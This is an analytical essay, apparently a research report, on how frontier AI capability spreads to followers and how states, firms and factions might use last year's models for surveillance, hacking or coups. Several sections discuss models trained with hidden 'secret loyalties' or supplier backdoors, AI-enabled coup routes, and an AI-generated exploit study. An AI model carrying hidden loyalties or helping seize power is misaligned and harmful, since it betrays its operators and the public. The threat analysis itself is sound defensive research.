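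By Cotra's formula, a follower with as much research labour as the leader but a tenth of the experiment compute would make discoveries at 32% of the leader's speed. If most of the labour came from AI running on the same scarce chips, the follower would also have a tenth of the labour, and its speed would fall to 10% (own calculations). Wider access to good models therefore doesn't spread automated research evenly, since that research needs chips for both the AI researchers and their experiments.

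Leading companies already use a great deal of compute this way. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* values OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents at the prices customers pay. Usage can't keep doubling roughly every month, since a year of that would multiply it about 4,000-fold. But even a few more months of such growth would take it beyond what most followers could afford.

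Followers, however, don't have to make every discovery themselves. Ho estimated that a developer that understands a new method may need only about three months to train a model with it. Diminishing returns also help followers, because the leader has to look for new ideas that are increasingly hard to find, while followers can use those that already work. But followers first have to learn those ideas, and Anthropic's redactions show that leaders are trying to prevent this.

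A shortage of compute could slow the leader too. If researchers spend half of each project waiting for experiments to finish, even infinitely fast thinking would only double their speed. Cotra's formula gives a larger speedup, with a hundred times as much labour making discovery ten times as fast. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

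Forecasters disagree about how soon that will change. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, published its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" in November 2026. Its forecasters all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow progress substantially. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In a debate published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

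An eight-month lead could matter far more if AI research is automated soon than if full automation takes until 2040. If automation made progress ten times as fast, that lead would be worth nearly seven years of progress at the old pace (own calculation). If full automation takes until 2040, followers have more than a decade to catch up repeatedly with earlier frontiers, and governments have that time to respond.

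### The same model with a hundred times more copies

Two actors with the same model can differ greatly in how many copies they can run. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, according to Live Science. Credit for the method is disputed. An actor with the same model but only enough chips to run 100 agents would need 8,800 hours, or just over a year, to do the same amount of work (own calculation).

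This assumes that the work divides perfectly among the agents. Some of it does, such as trying thousands of possible proofs or searching thousands of programs for flaws. Other work has to be done in order, and Cotra says that ten people don't get ten times as much valuable work done per hour as one. A hundredfold advantage in copies may therefore produce much less than a hundredfold advantage in results. But the owner of more chips can also let each copy work longer on a problem, which improves many models' answers.

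*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many AI chips manufacturers could make from 2025 through 2027, given the projected supply of the fast memory those chips need. Running top models nonstop, the chips could do as many hours of work as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. That is about 33 million to 167 million agents at once, if an employee works 40 hours a week (own calculation). With the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents.

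In 2025 Forethought estimated that AI companies could probably run millions or billions of copies of human-level AI by 2030, if AI used computation as efficiently as the brain. The newer estimate makes that number look plausible, although it covers the whole world's hardware, and today's agents do not match people at every task.

Most of this hardware will probably end up in the United States. According to Mantell and Stewart, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If the new chips follow the same pattern, the United States could run 24 million to 120 million top-tier agents, China 3 million to 17 million, and all other countries together 6 million to 30 million (own calculation). A data centre may belong to a foreign company, so a chip's location doesn't determine who controls it. But ownership is also very concentrated, as Stead and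 Hobbs's figure for three American companies showed.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, use satellite images to estimate that one of China's largest data centers, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. They expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes fewer chips than Nvidia, and its chips are less powerful and less efficient. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei's chips provide roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia's. They think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030, because American export controls limit the improvements it most needs.

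An actor that stops buying AI chips soon falls behind. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). Capacity for running agents has grown faster, rising 4.6-fold in one year while raw computing capacity rose 2.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). At that rate, an actor with 1% of the world's agent-running capacity would have about 0.2% a year later if it bought nothing more (own calculation).

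Followers can rent chips, but the price and availability depend on the owners. Sevilla found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Li and Bye raise the possibility that demand will instead grow too slowly, leaving a glut of agents that mid-tier actors could rent cheaply in large numbers. In a shortage, chip owners could serve themselves first and choose among their customers, and a government could press them to refuse some.

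The number of copies probably matters more for global dominance than for a local seizure of power. An actor that wants to outdo every rival in research, hacking and weapons design benefits from every additional agent, while monitoring the political opposition in a small country is a more limited task. If 10,000 agents running V4 Pro were enough for that, they would need about 1/190,000 of the hardware in Li and Bye's estimate (own calculation).

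### Models that outsiders cannot test

A developer may use a model internally for weeks or months before selling it, so measured lags are best read as minimums. If the leader has been using a better model for two months, the true lag is two months longer than the measured one. At the doubled pace of 28 points a year, two months amounts to nearly 5 points on Epoch's index (own calculation).

Mowshowitz thinks the acceleration in Anthropic's progress is clear only when its unreleased models are included, and that its public models alone could be read as steady progress with one jump at Mythos. nostalgebraist disagrees, arguing that public scores also show the change of pace in late 2025.

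OpenAI also has at least one unreleased model. The company's chart of pretraining loss showed an internal model that had improved noticeably on GPT-6.2, and Cotra and Denain left that model out when they calculated the trend. More than two months after the Navier–Stokes result, gw was still trying to infer from the chart's labels whether GPT-6.2 or a related internal model had produced the result.

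Developers' public statements can be uninformative too. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research considerably but put the effect at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. In that version, Anthropic added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two, though it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

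In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders learned of this possibility almost four months later, a delay about as long as some estimates of the whole lag between open and closed models.

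Withholding a model also slows followers down. They can't distil a model they can't query, so unless somebody steals its weights or leaks its methods, they must learn from an older one. Meanwhile, the developer can use the new model to write training code and run experiments for the next one. Releasing a model only to selected users, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, has a similar but weaker effect.

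Developers still have strong reasons to release their best models. They need revenue to pay for chips, and a company that waits may lose customers to a rival. Those reasons would weaken if a model became more valuable for internal research than for sale, or if a government became its main customer. Forethought worries that executives or officials could then demand exclusive access, citing security or productivity.

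OpenAI and Anthropic have recently become a little more open. OpenAI published its loss figures although it acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer picture of its position, and Anthropic followed within two weeks. The figures can help show whether one company's progress is speeding up, but they can't show how far apart the two companies are, because loss depends on the test data and on how each company divides text into tokens.

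### Will fewer projects remain at the frontier?

In April 2025 Forethought gave three reasons to expect fewer frontier projects. Rising costs could force weaker developers out, AI-driven research could put one project far ahead of the rest, and a government could centralize development.

Costs have risen, but so have the revenues that pay for them. Li and Bye report that leading developers' revenues have recently grown about fivefold a year, faster than the growth in compute spending quoted earlier for Anthropic and OpenAI. Investors can also cover some of the cost. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that in early November Anthropic was preparing a share sale that could become the largest initial public offering ever. If revenue growth stalled, some developers might have to merge or drop out. So far, high costs seem to have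 kept newcomers out more than they have driven leaders out.

Judging by public models, no company has clearly pulled ahead of its rivals through AI-driven research. Three companies held the top score on Epoch's index within a year. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had it on release in November 2025, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later held it with 169 points, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took it with 174 on 9 November 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both show signs of acceleration, so the feedback loop from AI-driven research may be strengthening a small group of leaders together. That would leave mid-tier actors further behind but still make it hard for any one leader to dominate the others.

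A small lead could quickly become a large one if AI sped up AI research much more than it does now. Two companies a month apart are nearly level at today's pace, but if progress were ten times faster, a month's lead would amount to ten months of progress at today's pace. Unreleased models make it hard to know whether one company has already moved ahead.

The US government has centralised AI development less than Forethought feared. In June 2026, Commerce Department restrictions led Anthropic to disable Fable and Mythos worldwide, but the order concerned who could use the models, and companies continued to develop their own. Chan and Huamani report that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety. A White House accord coordinates several projects without merging them. Under it, the leading companies agreed to establish safety standards, according to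 a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that Mowshowitz quotes.

The leaders may also agree to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this in September 2026. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Developers would commit not to cross each limit until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

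Such a pause would give followers time to catch up, though perhaps less than it seems. Lorica, summarising Anthropic's response, notes that companies could meanwhile put more effort into later stages of training and find better training methods. They might then advance rapidly when the limit rose. Followers outside the agreement could reach the limit within months and pass it, so the leaders would have good reason to ask governments to bind those followers too. Governments would then be deciding who may train frontier AI, which could cause the centralisation that Forethought warned against.

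## What smaller states, firms and factions can do with last year's AI

The leaders in AI have chips, secret methods and unreleased models that may keep everyone else behind for years, but a president who wants to cancel an election may not need to catch up. The judges, journalists and voters who might resist probably don't have frontier AI either, so the president only needs AI that is good enough for a particular job.

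### A fixed level or a lead

Some ways of gaining or keeping power need only a fixed level of capability. Face recognition is one, because human faces don't get harder to tell apart. Once software can identify a known activist from a street camera, a government gains little from a better version. The same is probably true of reading messages for signs of dissent and doing the routine paperwork of officials who have resigned.

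Other ways require a *lead* over an opponent who keeps improving. To break into a well-defended army's network, for example, an attacker must find flaws that the army's own experts and AI have missed.

But an actor only needs a lead over the opponent it faces. An army with old software and no security staff may lose to an opponent using last year's AI. A mid-tier actor can therefore have a lead inside its own country while trailing the best developers by a year.

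Surveillance and censorship can also get harder as people adapt to them. Protesters can wear masks, and dissidents can use AI to rephrase a banned slogan in thousands of ways, so the censor has to keep improving. But governments can respond with crude measures that need no AI, such as banning masks or shutting down the internet.

Last year's AI is cheap for tasks that need only a fixed level of capability. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists the price of Z.ai's open-weight model at $1.40 per million tokens read. Uganda has about 50 million people (Michigan Public, 2026). If ten million of them each wrote 1,000 tokens of messages a day, the government could have GLM-5.3 read all of these messages for about $5 million a year (own calculation).

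Getting the messages is harder because many are encrypted, and acting on the results is harder too. If the model wrongly flagged one writer in a thousand, the police would have 10,000 false leads every day. They could ignore most of them and still frighten people, but they would need officers to make the arrests.

### Five routes to a coup

Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI. Its fifth route covers conventional coups and backsliding, in which an elected leader removes the checks on their own power step by step. Not every route depends on having better AI than everyone else.

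In a *flawed command structure*, a country's military robots obey one person, even when the orders are illegal. The risk arises only if the army has already deployed robots that can do soldiers' work. The person giving the orders doesn't need more advanced AI than anyone else. A state that has never trained a model could import such robots, and its leader could insist on commanding them personally.

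Plotters could stage a coup without replacing the whole army with AI. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson says he thinks a tenth of a country's military AI could be enough if the other nine-tenths did nothing during a constitutional crisis. He draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which treats a military coup as a problem of coordination. Few officers want to fight their own side, so most back whoever they expect to win. Plotters seize the radio station and announce that the generals support them, and if nobody objects, the claim starts to come true.

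*Secret loyalties* are harder to arrange, because whoever builds them into a system needs enough of a lead over its testers to hide them. Forethought says that the deceptive behaviour developers can train into models today is basic and easy to discover. But a defence ministry with no one qualified to test a model can't look for such behaviour, which gives its supplier the lead it needs.

Hacking a military's AI systems requires a large lead over its defenders, because the attacker must disable or capture many systems at once. Forethought worries that if a single AI project designs most of a country's weapons, those weapons may all share the same flaws. A small army could have the same problem with much simpler technology if it buys all its drones from one manufacturer.

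A *secret build-up* is the hardest route for a mid-tier actor. Forethought imagines one project whose AI does more military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade, and whose robots then build the weapons without human workers who might leak the plan. Last year's AI offers no such advantage, and the factories would be hard to hide. However, Forethought also mentions that a head of state could abuse procurement to build up a personal guard. In a small country, the guard would need to outmatch only the national army, and it could do so with weapons already on the market.

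*Conventional coups* don't require AI. Forethought counts more than 200 successful ones between 1950 and 2010. According to Davidson, AI would help a leader remove checks on power in two ways. It could give the leader better strategy than the opposition, which works only if the opposition lacks similar AI. It could also replace officials who might object, which only requires the AI to be competent and obedient.

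| Route | What the plotter needs | Within a mid-tier actor's reach? |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | A fixed level, plus robots already in service | Yes, for a head of state who can buy them |
| Secret loyalties | A lead over whoever tests the system | Mainly for suppliers, where testing is weak |
| Hacking military AI | A large lead over the defenders | Only against a poorly defended army |
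| Secret build-up | A large lead, plus hidden factories | Very unlikely |
| Conventional coup or backsliding | A fixed level to replace officials, a lead to outwit opponents | Yes, and often without AI |

### States: what exported surveillance has done

Governments have bought surveillance AI from abroad for more than a decade. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021, in which sellers from 36 countries supplied buyers in 136. Chinese companies made 250 of the deals and American companies 215. China's sales of surveillance AI went disproportionately to autocracies and weak democracies, but its sales of other advanced technologies did not. American sales of surveillance AI showed no such pattern.

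The timing of the purchases suggests that buyers wanted to control unrest. When unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy was one standard deviation higher than usual, the chance that it bought surveillance AI from China that year rose by 7 to 10 percentage points, depending on what else the researchers controlled for. Purchases had not been rising beforehand, so the unrest probably prompted them. Imports of Chinese arms followed the same pattern. Mature democracies didn't respond to unrest this way.

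It is less clear whether the purchases kept anyone in power. Autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese AI in years of high unrest saw larger declines in election quality than those that bought less. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that the AI caused the decline, because a ruler tightening control may buy cameras and rig elections at the same time. Purchases of American AI were associated with a similar decline, though the estimate is less precise.

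They also found that only one of the 21 heavier buyers later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 lighter buyers. If the purchases made no difference, a gap at least this large in the lighter buyers' favour would arise by chance about one time in nine (own calculation).

Better evidence of cause and effect comes from inside China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) uses changes in the weather, which affect how likely people are to protest and are outside police control. Weather that usually encourages unrest led to less of it in places where the police had already bought more face recognition. AI bought by other branches of government had no such effect. Police agencies that bought more face recognition also later hired fewer officers and shifted towards desk jobs that use the technology.

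That is some of the best available evidence that AI can reduce a ruler's dependence on other people. The data go back to the early 2010s, when this kind of software was far worse than it is now. If it was already good enough to dampen protest, states with modest budgets have had adequate software within reach for years. But China also had cameras, detailed records and a large police force, and Beraja and colleagues don't think its political stability rests mainly on AI.

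Poorer states have bought surveillance equipment. In the CIVICUS interview *AI* (2026), the researcher Wairagala Wakabi discusses a study of 11 African governments that have together spent over $2 billion on surveillance systems, mostly Chinese. Wakabi says Uganda and Zimbabwe use theirs to identify and monitor activists, opposition leaders and protesters, even after protests have ended. In Mozambique, the authorities have reportedly put cameras in areas where the opposition is strong.

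Wakabi found no compelling evidence that the systems reduce crime or terrorism, the purpose governments give for them. ADF Magazine quotes Roberts, another researcher on the study, as saying that none of the 11 countries had made any visible effort to measure whether the systems work. Their value for repression is therefore also unmeasured.

Some of these governments bought the systems and lost power anyway. Zambia's president lost the 2021 election, and the governing parties of Senegal and Mauritius lost elections in 2024. Mauritius had spent $456 million, or about $360 per resident, while Nigeria spent slightly more in total but only about $2 per resident (own calculations). Cameras evidently don't keep a government in power when officials count the votes honestly and the army accepts the result.

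Uganda is the most cited case. In 2019 it agreed to pay Huawei $126 million for cameras with face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Uganda invests $126M in CCTV with facial biometrics from Huawei*. The Fiji Times carried a Wall Street Journal report from that year that Huawei technicians had helped Ugandan intelligence officials break into the encrypted messages of Bobi Wine, a musician turned opposition politician. Police then swarmed a concert. Huawei denied the report.

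If the report is right, skilled foreigners caught Wine by getting into a phone, not by using the cameras. Last year's AI may matter most for this kind of work, because a security service with a capable open-weight model might not need help from a foreign company's staff, who could refuse or talk to a reporter.

Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) argues that tyranny in Africa once needed informants and secret police but increasingly relies on software. Uganda uses the software alongside older methods. Michigan Public reports that the country held its January 2026 election under heavy security and an internet blackout. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; Uganda* (2026) describes military courts trying the president's opponents, and soldiers reportedly beating at least 18 journalists at a single by-election. All of this still depended on judges and soldiers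 following orders.

### Factions: cheap drones and small coalitions

Armed groups have had cheap air power for about ten years. Islamic State fighters dropped grenades from shop-bought quadcopters during the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017. In Myanmar, commercial and home-made drones helped groups fighting the military government overrun army outposts in late 2023. The army then acquired many drones and jammers and regained much of its advantage. In Syria, rebels led by Hayat Tahrir al-Sham used attack drones in the offensive that brought down Bashar al-Assad in under two weeks at the end of 2024.

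Syria is the most worrying of these cases because the rebels took the whole state. Drones helped them win, but thousands of armed men still had to enter the cities on foot or in trucks. Assad's soldiers had also largely stopped fighting, and his foreign backers were busy elsewhere.

People also flew nearly all of these drones, so the cases are better evidence of how fast cheap weapons spread than of the effects of AI. AI could remove two limits on such groups, jamming and the number of pilots. Software that recognises a target can guide a drone after jamming has cut its link to the pilot, as both sides in Ukraine have found, and better software could let one person direct many drones. A fixed level of skill is enough to hit a parked truck, but a group needs a lead to get past an army that keeps improving its defences, and the rebels in Myanmar lost theirs.

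A faction can also be a group inside the state, such as military officers. Singh argues that officers attempting a coup mainly have to convince other soldiers that it has already succeeded. Faked messages from commanders could help, and they need to fool people for only a few hours. Anyone can now imitate a voice convincingly, so most plotters already have the means to fake such messages.

Suspicion of fakery can have its own effects. In January 2019, junior officers in Gabon tried to seize power a week after the ailing president appeared in a stiff New Year video, which some of his opponents took for a deepfake. Loyal troops ended the attempt within hours. As people become more familiar with fakes, they may trust all broadcasts less, including real announcements by coup plotters or the government.

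*How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos*, a 2026 forum essay, argues that as hacking ability spreads, smaller groups can cause serious disruption. If models like Claude Mythos become widely available, a few people could attack important computer systems at a critical moment without recruiting experts. Attackers are already experimenting with AI. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) mentions that researchers at Dream, a security company, discovered an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents.

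The essay is persuasive about disruption but weaker on what happens next. Plotters who turn off the capital's phones for a day still need people to occupy the ministries, and the blackout may stop them from reaching the officers they hoped to win over. A group with a few loyal battalions could use the confusion, but a laptop alone probably wouldn't be enough.

### What a $1,000 attack can and can't do

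In October 2026 Epoch AI published a study of how quickly AI can exploit a flaw that defenders have already found. Repairs to open-source programs often become public before users receive the update, and anyone who studies a repair can work out what was wrong. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 published repairs to the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. The model produced working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, and a victim would have needed to click only once.

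The attacker in this situation doesn't need to be better than Firefox's own experts at finding flaws, because those experts have already found them. GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the closed frontier in hacking, but it was still fast enough to work out an attack before the update. The delay between repair and update meant that a fixed level of skill was enough, even without a lead.

The obvious use for a power-seeker is spying on individuals. A security service could attack the computers of a few hundred journalists, judges or opposition politicians at $1,000 per attack, a tiny fraction of the price of Uganda's cameras. An opposition group could do the same to officials. A service that already has the skills or can buy commercial spyware would gain less than one that has neither.

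The study is much weaker evidence about armies and governments as a whole. Breaking into a browser doesn't give anyone command of a country's drones, and military networks often keep their most important systems off the internet. The attacker's advantage also ends when users install the update. Developers can shorten the time attackers have by releasing repairs sooner or by keeping them private until the update is ready. Organisations that take months to update their computers, probably including many government offices in poor countries, will stay exposed for much longer.

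### Firms: controlling what others run

A firm without a frontier model can still control systems that other people depend on. It might run a city's cameras, maintain the software in an army's drones, or adapt an open-weight model for a ministry. If it can send updates to those systems, it can probably change what they do.

Such control can be hard for the customer to see. DFRLab's *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023) warns of a real risk that suppliers leave backdoors in the hardware and software they sell, but explains that African governments keep buying because the products are available and affordable. In *Digital Sovereignty in Postcolonial Africa*, Jili writes that sixteen African governments use Huawei's surveillance tools in their daily work, and calls this a leasing of sovereignty.

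Secret loyalty is therefore the most plausible route for such a firm. It could download a model, train a hidden instruction into it, and sell the result to a government that can't test it properly. Forethought recommends that armies build their AI with several independent suppliers, so that no single supplier can corrupt all of it. A small army that buys one fleet from one company on credit may not be able to do this.

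But a firm that had secretly gained control of a few systems could still be opposed by everyone it didn't control. In June 2023 the Russian mercenary company Wagner, which had thousands of experienced fighters, seized an army headquarters in Rostov and sent a column towards Moscow. Hardly any regular units joined, and Wagner's leader called the column back within a day. Robots wouldn't have turned back out of fear, but a firm would first have to acquire thousands of them without the state noticing.

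A firm is also easier to stop than a government. It needs a bank, a landlord and an electricity supplier, and courts can order all of them to cut it off. Firms have usually had more success by working through a state. The United Fruit Company, for example, lobbied Washington against Guatemala's elected government before the CIA helped overthrow it in 1954. A firm with last year's AI might find it easier to make a leader dependent on its systems than to replace that leader.

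### Money, organisation and suppliers

A group can have access to a technology without being able to use it. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that two things decide which armed forces adopt a major innovation: how much money it takes, and how much an organisation must change to use it well. Aircraft carriers require a lot of both, and more than a century after the first carriers, only a few navies operate large ones as a result. Suicide bombing costs very little, but a group must recruit, train and plan differently to use it. Some well-established groups, such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, never took it up in the way newer groups did.

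Last year's AI is cheap, so by this theory the main obstacle should be organisation. An army that wants AI to direct its drones has to rewrite its training, reorganise its units and persuade officers to give up the work that earned them their rank. If the theory is right, young organisations should also adapt faster than old ones. An insurgency or a new presidential guard might therefore use the same model better than the regular army, which would then find it harder to stop them.

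Horowitz's theory may fit some uses of AI better than others. An officer can ask a model for advice, and a censor's office can buy a finished product, without reorganising anything. The theory applies best to automating armies and ministries, which would shift power the most.

Hardware also limits adoption. A single server with eight H200 chips could hold GLM-5.3's 753 billion parameters at one byte each (own calculation), but running an entire civil service on the model would take far more chips and steady electricity. Africa Confidential's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that power shortages are holding back data centres across Africa and that a flagship project in Kenya has been suspended.

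Robots are an even bigger obstacle. No country has robots that can fully replace soldiers, let alone ones that others could buy in bulk. Once they exist, a small state will probably have to import them and will then depend on the seller for spare parts and updates. Wakabi describes the same dependence in Africa, where governments often buy surveillance systems with loans from Chinese state-linked banks and then rely on the vendors to maintain and upgrade them.

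Suppliers could use this to stop a coup, but a foreign government that favours the plotter could keep supplying parts, or even encourage the attempt. Africa Confidential's *Who governs Africa’s algorithms?* (2026) says Gulf states, Beijing and Washington are already buying influence in Africa with data centres and other AI infrastructure. A ruler with several eager suppliers is less vulnerable to being cut off by any one of them.

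### Will AI-enabled coups come to developing countries first?

Some people concerned about AI risk argued in 2026 that plotters will use advanced AI to seize power in developing countries. These countries use advanced AI without producing it, so they have little say over the rules it follows. A company can obey every law at home while its product helps someone seize power abroad. Foreign companies or governments might back a local group in return for minerals or political support. Once plotters had learned what works where safeguards are weak, others would use the same methods in richer countries.

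Much of this is plausible. Davidson points out that coups are very rare in robust democracies, and none of the 11 African countries in Wakabi's study has adequate laws on surveillance. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* lists other weaknesses that powerful AI could make worse, including weak state institutions and recurring armed conflict. A commenter on the forum essay about Mythos suggests that the countries most at risk are those with weak state capacity, a few critical computer systems and poor civilian control of the army.

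But poverty alone may be a poor guide to coup risk. LSE's *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?* describes student research on 150 countries over four decades, which found that rapid political and economic change predicted coups more reliably than long-run conditions did. If AI destroys many jobs quickly, it could raise the risk in countries that look stable now.

Plotters need AI least in the places where coups are easiest. Officers in Mali, Guinea, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon all took power between 2020 and 2023 with ordinary soldiers. Labour is also cheap in such countries, so a ruler can hire informants for less than it might cost to automate their work. A ruler who fears the army might still pay a lot for AI because it would be obedient. But replacing soldiers with AI requires the robots, chips and electricity that poor countries have the most trouble getting.

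The history of surveillance AI is also evidence against the idea that methods will be tested in poor countries and then spread to rich ones. Face recognition matured in China, a powerful state with a large budget. Police there used it before much of it went abroad, and poorer states bought it later. *AI-tocracy* found that firms became about three times as likely to start exporting after they won a contract from police in a place with recent unrest.

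The first coup in which AI gives plotters significant help will probably happen in a developing country, because most coups do. It may be hard to recognise, since officers everywhere now use AI for ordinary planning. But the first coup in which AI replaces the soldiers seems more likely in a country rich enough to buy an automated army, with courts too weak to question who commands it. Some middle-income countries could fit that description, and so could some wealthy autocracies that have never trained a frontier model.

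## Whether more capable actors raise or lower the risk

Each additional state, firm or faction with capable AI could try to take power, but it could also help stop others who try. People who agree on the facts about open-weight models can therefore still disagree about whether to welcome them.

### A simple count

A short formula shows what they disagree about. Suppose there are N power-seekers, each has a probability p of succeeding, and no attempt affects any other. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

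1 − (1 − p)^N

The values in this table are purely illustrative.

| Power-seekers | Chance of success for each | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 20 | 1% | 18% |
| 20 | 0.53% | 10% |
| 20 | 0.4% | 8% |

When each power-seeker's chance of success (p) is small, the total risk is close to p times the number of power-seekers (N). Going from one power-seeker to twenty therefore leaves the risk unchanged only if p falls to about a twentieth of its earlier value, or about 0.5% here. People who fear diffusion expect a smaller drop than that, and people who welcome it expect a larger one.

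Nobody has measured p. In the AXRP interview, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10% and called the number "very made up". He reached it by imagining two uncertain steps, each with a chance of roughly 40%, then wondered whether the estimate should be higher because a coup could come from either a company or the government.

The count also leaves out time. If twenty actors each have a 0.4% chance of succeeding in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds within ten years is 55% (own calculation). A single leader with a 10% chance of succeeding in the one year before rivals catch up poses a smaller total risk. A long period in which many actors have the means can therefore be more dangerous than a short one in which only one does, even if the risk in any one year is lower.

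Another assumption is that any power-seeker can succeed alone. Davidson suggests that an army could use AI from two companies, so that one company's system controls a robot and the other's can shut it down. Suppose each company independently has a 10% chance of corrupting its own system. The risk of a coup would be 19% if one corrupted system were enough to stage it, but 1% if both were needed (own calculation). Davidson thinks that two separate companies would provide much of the available protection, since each one's AI could also check the other's for secret loyalties. A second capable actor can therefore greatly reduce the risk if it can block the first.

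### What changes each actor's chances

Rivals, courts, citizens and neighbouring states can all lower p if their AI is about as good as the power-seeker's. A parliament could use it to search defence contracts for a clause that gives one person command of the drones, and an opposition party could use it to anticipate a president's next legal manoeuvre. Neighbours can also use force. In January 2017 troops from ECOWAS, a bloc of West African states, entered the Gambia after its president lost an election and refused to leave office. He went into exile within days.

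But people can see a plot coming and still be unable to stop it. For example, citizens with excellent AI might understand exactly how a president had captured the army but have no way to take it back. Davidson points out that nobody else can install AI on robots that the government controls. An outside system could analyse the situation and recommend a response, but would have no legal authority to act.

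People could still refuse to cooperate after a coup. Davidson gives the example of Ghana, where widespread discontent after a military coup eventually led to a more democratic government. He expects this pressure to weaken once AI can replace the people who withhold their work.

Diffusion also raises p for some actors. Cheap AI lets a small group do planning and hacking that once needed a large staff. A foreign sponsor can supply what the group still lacks, such as drones or a promise of recognition. Fear can also lead to more attempts. 80,000 Hours warns that if everyone thinks everyone else is trying to gain power, some will try to seize it first.

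The formula doesn't account for how a first success would change the odds for everyone else. Suppose one of twenty power-seekers succeeds and the other nineteen copy the method, raising each one's chance from 0.4% to 4%. The chance of at least one more coup then rises from 7% to 54% (own calculation). The chance of the first coup stays the same, because there is no earlier success to copy.

It isn't clear how much coup plotters imitate each other now. *Are Coups Really Contagious?* (Miller, Joseph and Ohl, 2018) found little evidence that coups spread across borders after accounting for other explanations, although the later run of coups in West and Central Africa between 2020 and 2023 looks like imitation. Methods that rely on AI might spread more easily, because a plotter can copy software more exactly than a general's personal authority. But defenders would also learn from the first success.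 If a hidden instruction in one army's drones brought down a government, other armies would presumably check theirs.

Earlier coups can also protect later ones. When officers took power in Niger in July 2023, ECOWAS threatened to intervene, as it had in the Gambia. The military governments of Mali and Burkina Faso, which had also taken power in coups, said they would treat an intervention as a declaration of war, and ECOWAS never sent troops.

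Attempts can also succeed together because they share a cause. If twenty armies ran their drones on the same open-weight model, one flaw could expose all of them. Suppose there is a 0.4% chance that such a flaw exists and somebody exploits it everywhere. The chance of any success is then 0.4%, compared with 8% for twenty independent attempts with a 0.4% chance each, but a success would bring down all twenty governments. The average number of successful coups is the same in both cases.

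### When a small advantage decides the contest

So far p has been a number chosen for illustration. Economists who study conflict often derive it from the strength of each side. They assume that a contestant's chance of winning is its strength s raised to some power m, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all contestants:

chance of winning = s^m / (s₁^m + s₂^m + … + sₙ^m)

The economist Jack Hirshleifer called m the *decisiveness* of a conflict. A side twice as strong as its rival is twice as likely to win at m = 1 and 32 times as likely at m = 5. The table starts with a leader twice as strong as each of ten rivals, and each later row changes one thing (own calculation).

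| Situation | Leader's chance at m = 1 | Leader's chance at m = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate rivals | 17% | 76% |
| Twenty separate rivals | 9% | 62% |
| Ten separate rivals, leader only 1.2 times as strong | 11% | 20% |
| Three of the ten rivals combine | 17% | 11% |
| All ten rivals combine | 17% | under 0.1% |
| Three of the ten rivals join the leader | 42% | over 99% |

If small advantages are decisive, doubling the number of rivals barely restrains the leader. Strengthening the existing rivals restrains it much more, and so does an alliance of only three rivals. Diffusion that just adds actors half as strong as the leader therefore restrains it only if small advantages aren't decisive or the rivals ally.

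The formula always produces a winner, so it can't show how likely anyone is to start a fight or whether the fight might end in stalemate. Hirshleifer studied that problem in "Anarchy and Its Breakdown" (1995) and found that a balance among armed rivals tends to last only when decisiveness is low, and that one side tends to end up with everything when it is high.

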